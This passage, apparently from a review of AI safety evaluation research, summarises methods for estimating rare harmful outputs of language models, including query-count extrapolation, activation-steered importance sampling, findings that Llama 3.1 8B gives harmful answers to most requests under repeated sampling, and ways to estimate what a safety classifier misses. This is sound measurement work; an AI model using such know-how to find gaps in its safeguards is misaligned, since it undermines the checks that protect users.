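where *c* and *d* are constants fitted to the ten highest probabilities in a test. The formula implies that −ln *Q* shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The forecast for the most dangerous query in 10,000 is then about 0.2%, and for the most dangerous in 100,000 about 1.7%.

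When the method used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, its predicted highest probability of a harmful output was within a factor of ten of the true one 86% of the time. Across tests of this kind, it underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The team mostly measured the probability of particular harmful outputs, because sampling complete answers many times takes a lot of compute.

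*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The method alters the model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the altered model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and each of those answers was 1,000 times less likely in the original, 500 samples give about 50 harmful answers and an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

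The same study shows that one answer per query is a poor test. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it wrote its most likely answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Even harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

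Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution and that attackers do not adapt. Their experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct an artificial distribution of prompts, so they do not need a sample of real queries. They then estimate a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. For example, three successive steps of 10% give 1 in 1,000. They studied excessively long and repetitive answers, and warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

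All three studies estimate what a language model will do. A developer could adapt the first two methods to estimate what a safety classifier will miss, by counting only harmful answers that the classifier passes, but none of the studies tested this. The developer would also need a judge much more accurate than the classifier. If 1 in 10,000 answers were harmful and passed by the classifier, and the judge wrongly labeled 1 in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, the estimate would be about 11 times the true rate.
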